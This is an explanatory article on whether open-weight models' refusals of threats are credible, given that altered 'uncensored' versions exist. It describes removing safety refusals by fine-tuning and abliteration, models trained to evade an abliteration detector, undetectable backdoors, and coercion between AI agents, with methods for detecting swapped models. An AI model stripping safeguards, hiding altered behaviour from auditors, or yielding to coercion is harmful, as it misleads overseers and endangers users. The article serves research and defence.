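# Altered versions of open-weight models and the credibility of refusal

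## What does it mean for a model's refusal to be credible?

A refusal is credible when the other side has good reason to expect it and takes it into account beforehand. Developers usually train their AI models to refuse certain requests. If a model is open-weight, anyone can download, run and change its weights, which are the numbers, set by training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Other people can therefore make versions that no longer refuse, and someone who deals with "the model" may be dealing with one of those.

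People often call open-weight models "open source", but the term is imprecise. Most releases leave out the training data and the training pipeline, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a document by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. The weights alone are still enough to run and change the model.

A developer cannot recall an open-weight model after releasing it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI models to show the difference. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, then restored the old version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month. OpenAI could publish a corrected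 version, but people who have the first one need not switch. They can also copy the file, modify it, host it themselves or pass it on without the developer seeing, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes.

The usual way to change a model is fine-tuning, which means further training on a comparatively small set of examples. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, give the example of making a model terse by training it on pairs of questions and short answers, such as a question about the president before Clinton and the answer "Bush Sr." The weights then shift towards short answers in general. Training on other pairs can remove a refusal, and Casper and colleagues put the number of text models that people have fine-tuned to disable safeguards in the thousands. Tse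 and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's safety training by accident. Removing refusals from the very largest models takes serious hardware and skill, but once one person succeeds, others can download the result.

An altered version (researchers also say derivative or variant) is a model that someone has made by changing published weights. The original and its altered versions form a family.

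### Two kinds of refusal

A model makes a safety refusal when it turns down a request because fulfilling it would be harmful, such as a user's request for help with a nerve agent. It makes a threat refusal when it turns down a demand backed by a threat. For example, a model handling a company's negotiations might refuse a rival's demand that the company leave the market or face a smear campaign.

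Refusing a dangerous request has little in common with refusing to give in to a threat. Agreeing to a dangerous request causes harm, whereas the harm from a threat comes from refusing and falls on the refuser or the people it acts for, so any case for refusing a threat has to rest on something other than the immediate consequences. Someone who wants help with a weapon can also look for a version of the model that complies, while a threatener has to deal with whichever version the target runs. The term "compliant version" should therefore specify whether the model complies with harmful requests or with threats, since it could easily do one and not the other.

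Most measurements of refusal concern safety refusals. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *Inter-Agent Influence* that research on how AI systems influence one another dealt almost entirely with jailbreaking, which means talking a model out of its safety refusals. They knew of no earlier study specifically about coercion between AI agents. Researchers have measured refusals of threats least, although the strategic question is whether such a refusal changes what the threatener does.

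Oesterheld and colleagues provide one of the few studies of how models respond to threats. They wrote 101 scenarios in which a model must decide whether to give in to a threat. In one, a fraudulent firm tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory or it will spread damaging rumours about the business. The researchers were testing surrogate goals, an added concern that makes an agent respond to a harmless threat (the threatener will burn its own money) as it would to a harmful one, but some of their incidental observations bear on threat refusal. In early trials some models seemed inclined never to give in, which would have made the experiment trivial, so the researchers rewrote the prompt to get more varied behaviour. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, such as "do this or I'll spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas", as readily as to real ones. Occasionally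 a model would not respond to the scenario at all. The researchers discarded those replies and sampled again, which was sensible because failing to engage with a threat is not the same as refusing to give in to it.

The fine-tuning runs used GPT-3.5 in April 2024, so the rates are weak evidence about current models. But they suggest that a model's response to threats can be measured and trained on its own.

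### Why refusing a threat can pay

The idea that it helps to be unable to give in goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that the power to constrain an opponent may depend on the power to bind oneself. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can either take $16,000 or keep the house.

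Threats work on the same principle. Carrying one out usually leaves the threatener worse off, because the target has already refused and there is nothing left to gain. The threatener would rather not do it, either before or after the refusal. It still has a reason to commit to it in advance, because the threat is what gets the money and doesn't have to be carried out if it works.

The target of a threat can also bind itself. Schelling observed that if the target has already committed itself to refusing, a threat cannot change what it does and can only guarantee damage to both sides. A threatener who knows this has no reason to begin. In his examples, refusing takes no courage because the people involved have given up the ability to yield. A police officer writes the licence number on a numbered ticket before speaking to the driver, so the driver has nothing to gain from a threat. Bank vaults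 have time locks, and Yale had a rule that instructors could not change a grade once they had recorded it.

A simple game makes the sums explicit. A threatener decides whether to threaten a target, and the target, if threatened, gives in or refuses.

| What happens | Threatener gets | Target gets |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Threat, and the target gives in | +100 | −100 |
| Threat, and the target refuses | −20 | −150 |

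The last row assumes that the threatener has bound itself to carry out any threat it makes. Otherwise it would back down after a refusal and save the 20, and a target who knew this could ignore the threat. Real threateners often cannot bind themselves so firmly. The assumption favours the threatener, which makes the game a hard test for refusal.

A target that decides only when the threat arrives gives in, because yielding leaves it at −100 and refusing leaves it at −150. The threatener foresees this, makes the threat and collects 100. If the target has decided beforehand to refuse and the threatener knows it, the threatener expects −20 from making the threat and 0 from not making it, so it makes no threat and the target ends at 0. If the target is just as committed to refusing but the threatener mistakes it for one that will yield, the threatener makes the threat, and the target refuses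 and ends at −150. The same disposition to refuse therefore gives the target either the best or the worst result in the table, depending on what the threatener believes.

Schelling argued that giving up one's freedom to yield is a needless sacrifice unless the other side can see it before committing itself to a threat, because showing obstinacy after that does no good.

A serious objection to this is that threateners can commit themselves too. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on the conditions under which threats succeed, considers the extreme case of two agents who can predict each other perfectly. The threatener might foresee refusal and give up, but it seems just as plausible that the threatener verifiably commits first and the target, foreseeing that, gives in. The essay finds no obvious solution. In the game above, a threatener could resolve to threaten everyone regardless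 of what it expects them to do, and a settled refuser would then take the −150. Refusal therefore protects a target only from threateners whose decision still depends on what they expect to happen. But a threatener who threatens everyone loses 20 on each refuser, so it comes out ahead only if the proportion of targets who give in is above the threat threshold.

The game also covers only a single encounter, so it understates how much a target loses by giving in. A target known to have given in once encourages further demands.

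### The disposition, the belief and the system that answers

Schelling mentions trucks that carry a sign saying that the driver does not control the alarm and lock system. The example separates three things that are easily confused: a lock that really does not open for the driver, the thief's belief in that lock, which the sign is meant to produce, and whether this particular truck has the lock or only the sign. A thief who has read the manufacturer's tests and fully trusts them can still doubt that the truck in front of him has the lock.

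A model's disposition to refuse depends on its weights and any instructions the operator adds. Others can come to believe in that disposition through published tests, reputation or direct experiment. But the reply to a threat comes from whichever weights are loaded at the time, and those may not be the weights on which the belief was based. This problem hardly arises with a person, because the person known for stubbornness is the one who answers the threat. It does arise with an open-weight family, because the operator can make an unseen swap, replacing one version with another without changing anything the other side can observe.

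Schelling also wrote that sending an agent to bargain on one's behalf works if the agent's instructions are difficult or impossible to change and the other party can see that they are. Published weights make a model's behavior easy to check, because anyone can download the original, threaten it thousands of times in private and count how often it gives in. Human negotiators don't face this kind of testing. But published weights don't make the model hard to change, since whoever runs a copy can alter it.

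Another of his thought experiments is even closer to the case of open-weight models. He imagined a society in which the words "cross my heart" are absolutely binding, but only for members of a certain cult. Being able to commit themselves gives members the advantage in every bargain, provided that everyone knows who belongs. In a family of models, some versions would keep refusing and others would not, but they may all have the same name, so people may not know which kind they are dealing with.

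### Programs that read each other

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) models a setting in which commitments are perfectly visible. Players submit computer programs to play for them, and each program can read the other's text before acting. The main example is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. The texts match, so both cooperate. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the most he can get is the payoff for mutual defection, which is lower than the payoff for mutual cooperation. So neither player has a reason to deviate, and cooperation is stable even though they play the game only once.

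The same openness does not settle the threat game in the refuser's favour. Tennenholtz also proved that programs of this kind can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least as much as the others can hold him down to. A threatener can hold the target down to −100, because the target's best reply to a threat is to give in, while the target can hold the threatener down to 0 by refusing. Two outcomes that meet both conditions are "no threat", with 0 for each player, and "threat, and the target gives in", with 100 for the threatener and −100 for the target. Transparency therefore allows both successful refusal and successful extortion as stable outcomes, much as in the case of the perfect predictors.

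These constructions also break easily, because a text comparison treats a program with one extra blank space as a different program. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call Tennenholtz's equilibria very brittle and prefer programs that run the other program and look at what it does. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study programs that search for a proof of how the other will behave, so differences in wording don't matter. This approach is more useful for model families than comparing text, since any fine-tuning, harmless or not, changes the file.

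All of this work assumes that the program others can read is the program that acts. In Tennenholtz's set-up, a shared computer receives the programs and runs exactly those. Critch and colleagues define every agent as carrying a valid copy of its own source code. This is a fair assumption in a mathematical model. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, count model weights among the things that can serve as a "program", and they call full transparency a strong assumption. In practice, they write, agents may know little more about each other than that they come from the same base model family or company. A threatener can read every weight of an open-weight model and still not know whether that is the model it is dealing with.

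### Threats without a message

The entry *acausal trade* on LessWrong, a forum where much of this theory developed, describes a further case, in which two agents never make contact. Each benefits by predicting what the other wants and doing it, although they may have no way to communicate and no direct evidence that the other exists. The trade is called "acausal" because neither agent has any causal influence on the other, so they rely entirely on prediction.

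An acausal threat is the hostile counterpart. A threatener predicts what a distant agent would do if that agent worked out that the threatener might exist, what it wants, and what harm it would do if refused. The threatener has a reason to bind itself to the harm if it predicts that the agent would comply, but not if it predicts that the agent would refuse. The target never receives a demand, so if it gives in, it does what it has inferred the threatener wants.

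How a target should respond to a threat depends on its theory of rational choice. Causal decision theory counts only what an act causes, so once the threat has been made, the target compares −150 for refusing with −100 for giving in, and gives in. *Factors of extortion scenarios* contrasts this with theories that also count the link between an agent's decision and other agents' predictions of it. On these theories, the target should refuse if refusing makes it sufficiently more likely that the threatener foresaw the refusal and never made the threat, even when giving in would be better once the threat has been made. If the threatener predicts well and acts on its predictions, the target compares 0 for a policy of refusing with −100 for a policy of giving in.

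The case is theoretical, but it removes some of the usual defences against threats. Schelling noted that a racketeer cannot sell protection to a customer who is never at home. Being unreachable does not help here, because no message is sent, and a target clever enough to work out the threat has in effect received it. The threatener, however, cannot send a test demand or inspect a machine, so it has to reason from what it knows about the kind of agent it is threatening. If that agent is an open-weight model, the kind includes every altered version.

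## How easily is refusal removed, and does the change extend to threats?

Removing a model's safety refusals is cheap. People can fine-tune the refusals away or edit them out of the weights directly, which hobbyists call "abliteration". In 2024 one team stripped most of the safety training from a model with 70 billion weights for under $200, according to *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), a Drexel University study. The job used to need an expert, but software had automated it by May 2026, when NPR published *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. The head of an AI security company told NPR that a $400 laptop was now enough.

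Removing refusal is less certain to work on the largest models, and it often makes them worse at other things. But it can work on capable recent models. Stokel-Walker reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026) that when Anthropic tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.AI, without its safeguards, the model complied with every harmful request in one set of tests. Refusal has also not become steadily harder to remove. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) found that newer models kept more of their refusals than their predecessors in some cases and fewer in others.

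*Uncensored AI in the Wild* tested 20 altered versions and five unmodified models on 50 unsafe requests, on topics such as phishing, election disinformation and evading regulation. All but three of the requests were worded without tricks. On average, the altered versions complied wholly or partly with 80.0% of the requests, and the unmodified models with 19.2%. Size made no consistent difference, and a version with 14 billion weights ranked sixth for compliance, ahead of much larger ones. Compliance rose from almost nothing to more than 75% for requests for harmful instructions, and rose least for requests for biased content.

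The study compared 20 altered models with only five unmodified ones, so it could not test each altered model against its own original. One of the five, a small DeepSeek model, already complied with 39% of the requests. The altered models refused or answered badly about a fifth of the time, so even a model that its publisher advertises as uncensored may still refuse some requests.

### Repositories, downloads and users

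Altered versions are easy to find, but it is hard to say how many people use them. In September 2025 the Drexel researcher searched Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, for labels such as "uncensored" and found 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts. A repository is a folder that usually holds one model, and the site had more than two million models, so the altered versions were well under 1% of the total.

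The count probably includes some models that it shouldn't. The search terms included "roleplay", which does not imply that anyone has removed a model's refusals. More than half of the repositories held files in a format designed for home computers, and a single account had 1,593 repositories, so many entries are likely to be repackaged copies of the same models. The count also misses versions that nobody published. A company that alters a model to run its own negotiations has no reason to upload the result, but a threatener might meet that kind of version.

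Later counts used narrower searches. In May 2026, NPR found over 6,000 models with refusal edited out, up from about 600 in 2024. In July 2026, Stokel-Walker counted more than 6,500 under three common labels. Both totals are lower than the Drexel one, but the searches covered different things, so the difference does not show that altered versions have become rarer. The tenfold rise NPR reported is more informative because it concerns one kind of altered version at two dates.

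Hugging Face occasionally removes a model. Stokel-Walker found that in October 2026 the site took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its publisher had advertised for cyberattacks, but that the same publisher still offered another version without refusals a month later.

Download counts are a closer measure of use than repository counts, and they suggest that altered versions are used more modestly. The altered versions in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* had 43.1 million downloads in total, with figures missing for about a tenth of the repositories. One ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million. Five accounts supplied 60.6% of the altered versions' downloads, and 20 accounts supplied 85.8%, so testing models from a few publishers could show a lot about how the popular altered versions behave.

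But the number of downloads is not the number of users. Someone who rents a new cloud machine each morning may download the same model every day, while a business can download a model once and serve thousands of customers with it. Few hosting services seem to offer altered versions. The Drexel researcher looked at one large service in October 2025 and found one uncensored model among the 529 it offered. Most people who use altered versions presumably run them on their own machines, where, as NPR notes, the original developer cannot see what they ask.

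In the threat game, the important quantity is the compliant share, the proportion of agents a threatener might face that would give in. Repository counts are a poor guide to this share because they ignore how widely each version is used. If 90 of a family's 100 published versions have lost their refusals but 99% of the agents in use run the original, a threatener who meets one of those agents at random will almost certainly face the original. These counts also measure compliance with harmful requests, not with threats.

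### What else changes when refusal goes

People who remove refusal from a model usually want to leave everything else unchanged. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, tested whether they succeed, using a task that contains nothing to refuse.

The model plays the research director of a simulated investment fund. It reads a fixed set of briefings and predicts whether a company's share price on the Warsaw stock exchange will rise or fall. Fafuła used two open-weight families, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen, and compared each original with an altered version. Both altered versions came from the same third-party publisher. Each of the four models made 5,400 predictions, covering 60 companies over 18 weeks with five attempts at each. The originals never refused the task, so any difference between an original and its altered version was a side effect of the alteration. Because nobody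 can reliably predict weekly share prices, such differences reflected the models' tendencies more than their skill.

Both altered versions were more optimistic than their originals. The altered Gemma predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often, and the altered Qwen 7.4 points. Fafuła had predicted this direction in writing before collecting the data. When asked to criticise their own decisions, they wrote more and used fewer words expressing uncertainty than the originals did.

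Other changes differed between the families. On a scale from 0 to 1, the altered Qwen's stated confidence rose by 0.109, while the altered Gemma's fell by 0.008, a tiny but statistically significant drop. The original Qwen chose the shortest forecasting period about 95% of the time and the altered one about 55%, whereas both versions of Gemma almost always chose it. The consistency of the models' opinions didn't change much. When Fafuła repeated a question, every version gave the same answer more than 90% of the time.

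So removing refusal can alter how a model makes decisions that have nothing to do with safety. It is less clear whether this would make a model more or less likely to give in to a threat. Suppose the target in the threat game does not know whether the threatener will follow through. The target loses 100 if it gives in. If it refuses, it loses 150 if the threatener follows through and nothing if the threatener backs down, so refusing is better when it puts the chance of follow-through below two-thirds. A target that puts the chance at 70% gives in. If removing refusal made it more optimistic and lowered its estimate by 12 points, to 58%, it would refuse.

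That would make the altered version harder to threaten. But an optimistic target might also expect paying once to end the matter, and so give in more readily. Optimism about share prices also may not carry over to threats.

The study covers only one altered version per family, so a different publisher's edit of the same model might have different effects. Fafuła also had trouble making a fair comparison. An earlier pilot used two models compressed with different software, and Fafuła could not reproduce its main finding with uncompressed models. The altered Gemma then turned out to come with an outdated formatting file that garbled its instructions, so Fafuła discarded that run and repeated it.

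Mistakes like these also matter outside the laboratory. Nearly half of the repositories in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* had labels indicating compression. An altered version may behave differently from its original because of how someone packaged it, not because of changes to its refusals.

### What makes one agent grant another's demand

Giving in to a threat is one way of granting a demand, and there is more evidence about demands in general. Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues (2026), in *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations*, had fifteen models play 1,049 games in pairs. One model, the holder, started with $100 that it had supposedly won in a lottery. It was instructed to put keeping the money first but could donate if that seemed reasonable. The other model, the requester, tried to raise money for a good cause, and each could send up to ten messages. Every model played both roles against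 every other, so the researchers could separate the holder's influence from the requester's.

The amount given depended mainly on which model held the money. The holder's identity explained 47% of the variation, and the requester's explained 2%. A few extreme models account for part of this gap: three holders gave away almost nothing, and two models that the researchers had fine-tuned themselves gave unusually large amounts. Without these models, the figures are 22% and 4%. The researchers also varied the appeal. In half of the games, the requester asked for help for one particular person, and in the other half for a group in a humanitarian crisis. The requesters wrote quite different messages, but the holders gave away 19.8% of the money for one person and 22.0% for a group, too small a difference to distinguish from chance.

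Most holders either gave nothing or made a large first gift and kept giving. They gave nothing in 47% of games and everything in 11%. Holders gave everything in 4% of games when their first gift was $5 or less, and in 95% when it was more than $50. Models that usually refused the opening request tended to lose the least, with exceptions such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, which refused only 27% of opening requests but made small gifts and lost about 11% of its money overall.

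Even before anyone altered them, open-weight models differed a lot in how much of their money they gave away. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave away 1.9%, and Mistral-Nemo gave away 42.8%. A threatener therefore cannot assume that the original model in a family is the one that resists threats.

Sadab and colleagues then tried to change the holder by training it. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on 8,000 conversations in which an assistant persuades someone. None of the conversations were hostile or aimed at refusal, but they contained hardly any examples of saying no. As a holder, the model gave away 12% of its money before the training and 84% afterwards.

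The researchers also did the reverse, training an even smaller model on 842 replies by two holders that had kept all their money. Its losses fell from 95% to 1%. They then trained a copy of the same small model to be a better requester. It took 99% of the money from the untrained holder but 2% from the trained one.

The first of these results is less secure than the second. The original Qwen3-8B ran through a commercial service, while the fine-tuned one ran as a compressed copy on a local machine. A similar mismatch spoiled Fafuła's pilot. The researchers also did not train a comparison model on conversations that included refusals. In the second experiment, they used the same compressed model both times and switched the new training on or off.

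Nobody in these games asked for anything harmful, so a test of safety refusals would not have detected either change. A company that fine-tunes a model to write sales messages could unintentionally make it much more willing to give in to other agents, without deliberately removing any safety refusals. Nobody would label the result "uncensored", so the thousands of altered versions that people have counted may not include the ones most willing to give in.

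An altered version can also be tougher than the original. Someone worried about threats could fine-tune a model to hold out, but these games don't show whether that would work, because the rules barred requesters from making threats. The holders also had instructions to keep the money, and the differences between them might have been smaller with neutral instructions.

Instructions alone can have a large effect. In *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?*, Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026) had models bargain as buyers and sellers of consumer products, with personalities assigned in the prompt. GPT-4o agents reached a deal in 37% of negotiations when given no personality, 71% when described as very agreeable, and 1% when described as unkind, selfish and distrustful. The disagreeable agents still moved from their opening offers and made counteroffers about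 as often as before, but they almost never accepted an offer. The deal rate for the open-weight DeepSeek V3.1 rose from 18% to 26% with the agreeable prompt and fell to zero with the disagreeable one.

A test with a more neutral paraphrase showed that part of this came from the harsh wording rather than the personality itself. Reaching a deal is also not the same as giving in, since both sides may gain from it. But the weights stayed the same throughout, so even a threatener who knew exactly which version of the model it was dealing with would have to guess what the operator had told the model.

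### How models respond to threats

Results on refusing charity appeals do not necessarily apply to refusing threats, because the holder loses nothing by refusing an appeal but may lose a lot by refusing a threat.

The surrogate-goal experiment by Oesterheld and colleagues did involve threats, but it used models from 2023 and 2024. How readily the models gave in depended heavily on the prompt, which suggests they had no settled policy for a threatener to rely on.

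The researchers also tested whether fine-tuning could change a model's response to one kind of threat without changing its response to others. They used 69 of their 101 scenarios to train GPT-3.5 to treat a threat to burn money like an ordinary one, then ran each of the other 32 scenarios 20 times to measure how often the model gave in. After training, it gave in to new money-burning threats about as often as it had originally given in to ordinary ones. Its response to ordinary threats hardly changed, and it did not give in to pointless ones more often than before.

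Fine-tuning also shifted the model's choices by about nine percentage points in 1,216 scenarios the researchers wrote in which money might burn for some reason other than a threat. Still, training could change the response to one kind of threat almost independently of the response to another. That counts against the idea that a model has a single tendency to say no, and that removing it in one place removes it everywhere.

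More recent models can be dangerously stubborn. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of opposing states in a nuclear crisis. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. No model ever chose to accommodate the other side or withdraw, even under acute pressure, and at most they reduced the level of violence.

In this simulation, threats continued even though the models refused, and conflict sped up when both sides were highly credible. This is a bad result for refusal, which is supposed to discourage threats. The role may explain some of it, since a model playing a head of state in a nuclear crisis has many confrontational examples to draw on. All three models are proprietary, so the simulation included no altered versions of an open-weight model.

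Smith and colleagues tested a threat game closer to everyday life. Two AI assistants had to agree on a time for a meeting between their users. Each user's favourite slot clashed with something in the other's calendar, and exactly one slot suited both. In some runs, the researchers instructed one assistant to get its user's favourite slot by persuasion. In others, they instructed it to use coercion, and it could put a permanent negative review on the other user's record or report the other assistant for misconduct, which might lead to that assistant's suspension. The table shows how often the assistant making the demand got the slot it wanted.

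| Model on the receiving end | No pressure | Persuasion | Coercion | No meeting agreed under coercion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B (open-weight) | 1% | 47% | 79% | 20% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 8% | 62% | 73% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 1% | 13% | 83% |

The coercion column does not measure how often each model gives in to threats. In both the persuasion and the coercion runs, the demanding assistant had instructions to hold on to its preferred slot, and persuasion alone got it that slot in 62% of runs against GPT-5.4 mini. Some of the success under coercion must therefore come from persistence. The totals also include runs in which the demanding assistant never made the threats it had instructions to make. The Claude models almost always declined to make them.

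When the demanding assistant did use coercive tactics, it got worse results on average than in runs with no pressure. This may be because it used them only when the other side was already holding out. The coercion runs also allowed only eight messages, compared with twelve in the others, so some negotiations that ended without a meeting might have reached a deal if they had gone on longer.

Even so, the same demanding assistants got their way six times as often against Gemma as against Claude. As in the charity games, the result depends a lot on which model receives the demands. Claude's refusals also had a downside, because most of its negotiations ended with no meeting, which was worse for both users than the slot that suited them both.

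Smith and colleagues also tested agents whose job was to approve or reject another agent's work. Coercion had a smaller and less consistent effect on these agents, and those that approved after a threat never gave the threat as their reason. A model's response to threats may thus depend on its job as well as its weights. None of the threatened models was an altered version with its refusals removed.

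### Whether one kind of refusal predicts the other

The loss of safety refusals is weak evidence that a version will give in to threats, though the evidence is stronger when the threatener demands something harmful. If a threatener tells an agent to write malicious software or leak its user's data, an unmodified model has two reasons to refuse, the threat and the harm. A version without safety refusals has lost the second reason. But if the threatener wants money, or wants a company to leave a market, safety training may have had little effect on whether the model refused in the first place.

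Removing refusal might also affect how a model responds to threats in a less direct way. Smith and colleagues report that when Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected another agent's work after a threat, it added in 13% of cases that approving under coercion would itself be a failure. A model might learn a principle like that in the same training that teaches it to refuse harmful requests. Removing refusal might then damage the principle too, though nobody has shown that this happens.

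Another possibility is that removing refusals makes a model more obedient in general. Its response to a threat would then depend on whom it obeys. An altered version that follows its operator more closely would resist if the operator told it to, while one that goes along with whoever wrote to it last would give in. The tests on harmful requests cannot distinguish between these cases, because the same person gives the instructions and makes the request.

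No published experiment appears to have tested an original model and its refusal-stripped version on the same threats. Fafuła's matched pairs could be used for this, either in the scenarios of Oesterheld and colleagues or as the threatened side in the scheduling game, with the same instructions and compression for both models in a pair. The experiment would have to separate demands that are harmful in themselves from demands that are merely disadvantageous to meet, since the argument for a link is much stronger for harmful demands. It should also include versions fine-tuned for an innocent purpose such as sales. The charity games suggest that these could give in to threats more easily than the versions people call uncensored.

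## Can a counterparty tell which version it is facing?

What a counterparty can find out depends mostly on what it can see. If it has the weight files, it can check exactly whether they are the original ones. If it can only ask questions and read the answers, it has to rely on statistics, which work best when nobody is trying to deceive it.

### With the weight files in hand

The simplest check is to compare hashes. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file, and changing even one bit of the file changes the hash. If a file's hash matches the one the developer published for the original weights, the file is the original for all practical purposes. The check has to cover the weights themselves. In one of the pairs that Fafuła compared, the original and the version without refusals had identical configuration files and tokenizers (the component that splits text into pieces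 for the model), so checking only those files would not have told the two versions apart.

A counterparty learns much less from a mismatched hash than from a matching one. Compressing the weights or converting them to another format also changes the hash, even if the model behaves almost exactly as before. The counterparty knows that the file is not the original, but not how it was changed.

Hurtado (2026), in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, tests a narrower question, whether someone has removed a model's refusals. The check compares the model with a trusted copy of the original, using two measurements. The first is how differently the model processes harmful and harmless prompts internally, a gap that shrinks when refusal is removed. The second is the pattern of changes in the weights, which is usually simple and concentrated after refusal is removed. In a test on 57 public versions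 without refusals and 37 harmlessly modified models, the check caught 53 of the 57. On model families not used to set the cut-off, it caught 90% of the versions without refusals and wrongly flagged 11% of the harmless ones.

The check fails if the supposed original is itself a version without refusals. An owner can also train a model to pass it. Hurtado did this with one small model, which still gave unsafe answers to all 20 harmful test prompts. Hurtado concludes that the comparison has to start from a hash signed by the publisher or from a hardware-attested lineage.

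Inspection also has a theoretical limit. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) studies models that behave normally except on inputs carrying a secret trigger. It calls such a backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the model from a normally trained one. According to *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026), undetectable backdoors are possible in any class of model if the inspector can only query it. If the inspector can see every weight, the proof covers only one construction, which is far simpler than a language model. A counterparty that can only query a language model therefore has no general guarantee of detecting a changed response to threats. There is no proof that such a change could be hidden from a counterparty that can read all the weights.

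It is still possible to test whether a file that is not the original descends from it. Training starts from random weights, and traces of them remain after fine-tuning. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) measures how similar two models are and compares that with the similarity expected if they had started independently. The method identified every related pair among the 210 pairs formed by 21 open-weight models, and it kept working after long fine-tuning. A second test, which matches the two models' internal activity, is designed to resist deliberate disguise.

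These tests show that two models are related, but not which came first. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) proposes a way to find the order. Fine-tuning makes a model assign higher probability to the text it was trained on, and any later version made from that model should inherit the increase.

### With only answers to go on

A counterparty usually sees only the model's replies, not its files. It could ask the model what it is, but *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that a one-line instruction from the operator could usually make a model claim to be a different model. Even without such an instruction, models could name their family and developer but little else. Comparing answers word for word doesn't work either. Cai and colleagues sent 100 questions to commercial services with randomness turned off, and the answers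 never exactly matched those from their own copies of the same models.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned the problem into a statistical one. A language model picks its words partly at random, so each model produces a characteristic spread of answers. The test asks whether two sets of answers come from the same spread:

1. Choose a set of prompts and send each one to the service several times.
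2. Run the published original and collect the same number of answers, with the same settings.
3. Compare the answers position by position, and check whether answers from different sets differ more than answers within a set.
4. Shuffle all the answers together, split them at random into two new sets and measure the difference again. Many repetitions show how large a difference chance alone produces.
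5. If the real difference is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, conclude that the service is not running the original in the same way.

The test's median power (its chance of detecting a real difference) was 77.4% against compressed and watermarked versions. In a harder setting, where the test saw only characters, it always detected a swap between models of different families, but it detected some swaps within the Llama family only about three-quarters of the time. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints (addresses at which providers offer a model) that served Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. The answers from 11 differed from those of Meta's weights. Compression or a wrongly implemented setting can cause such a difference, so it doesn't show that the providers were dishonest.

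*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the service. The tester runs the original model 100 times on the same prompt and ranks the service's answer among the 100 results by how predictable its words are to the original. If the service runs the same model, every rank is equally likely, so the ranks spread out evenly over many prompts. If they bunch together, something has changed. The test detected harmful fine-tuning and hidden instructions meant to disable refusals. It mostly missed light compression, but that matters little to someone worried about refusals.

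Both tests work best when an honest operator runs the model just as the tester does, but real operators choose their own settings and usually don't announce them. *API-TAIL* (2026) allows for this. It uses the original model to calculate how surprising each answer is, adjusts for how much randomness the service seems to use, and counts the answers that remain very surprising. The tester sets the limit for that count by first running the original in 16 to 19 plausible configurations. When the two older tests were adjusted to accept the same range of configurations, neither ever caught a service that answered 10% of requests with a different model.

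*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a test for changes over time. The tester searches for prompts on which two possible first words of the answer are almost exactly tied, so that even a tiny change in the weights breaks the tie. The tester then records the answers and asks again later.

| Test | Answers needed from the service | False alarms | Example of a small change it detected |
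|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 250 (25 prompts, 10 answers each) | Set at 5% | 42 steps of light fine-tuning, more than half the time |
| Zhu and colleagues | 100 (one per prompt) | Set at 5% | Fine-tuning on 500 examples, within the first pass through them |
| *API-TAIL* | 200 (one per prompt) | At most 6.9% on any of 26 honest endpoints | Another model answering 10% of requests, at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings |
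| Chauvin and colleagues | 15, after 250 earlier ones and a search for suitable prompts | Depends on the cut-off | One step of fine-tuning, with a score of 0.87 |

The score of 0.87 means that, given one changed and one unchanged model, the test would rate the changed one as more suspicious 87% of the time. *API-TAIL* had one conspicuous failure, when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform. In long answers, the test almost never detected this substitute, even when the substitute handled a quarter of the requests.

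Change detection is the closest of these methods to a test for an unseen swap. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One of these changes matched a provider's public notice that it had redirected requests for a small Mistral model to an entirely different model. But the test cannot identify what changed, or whether the service was running the original model before the change.

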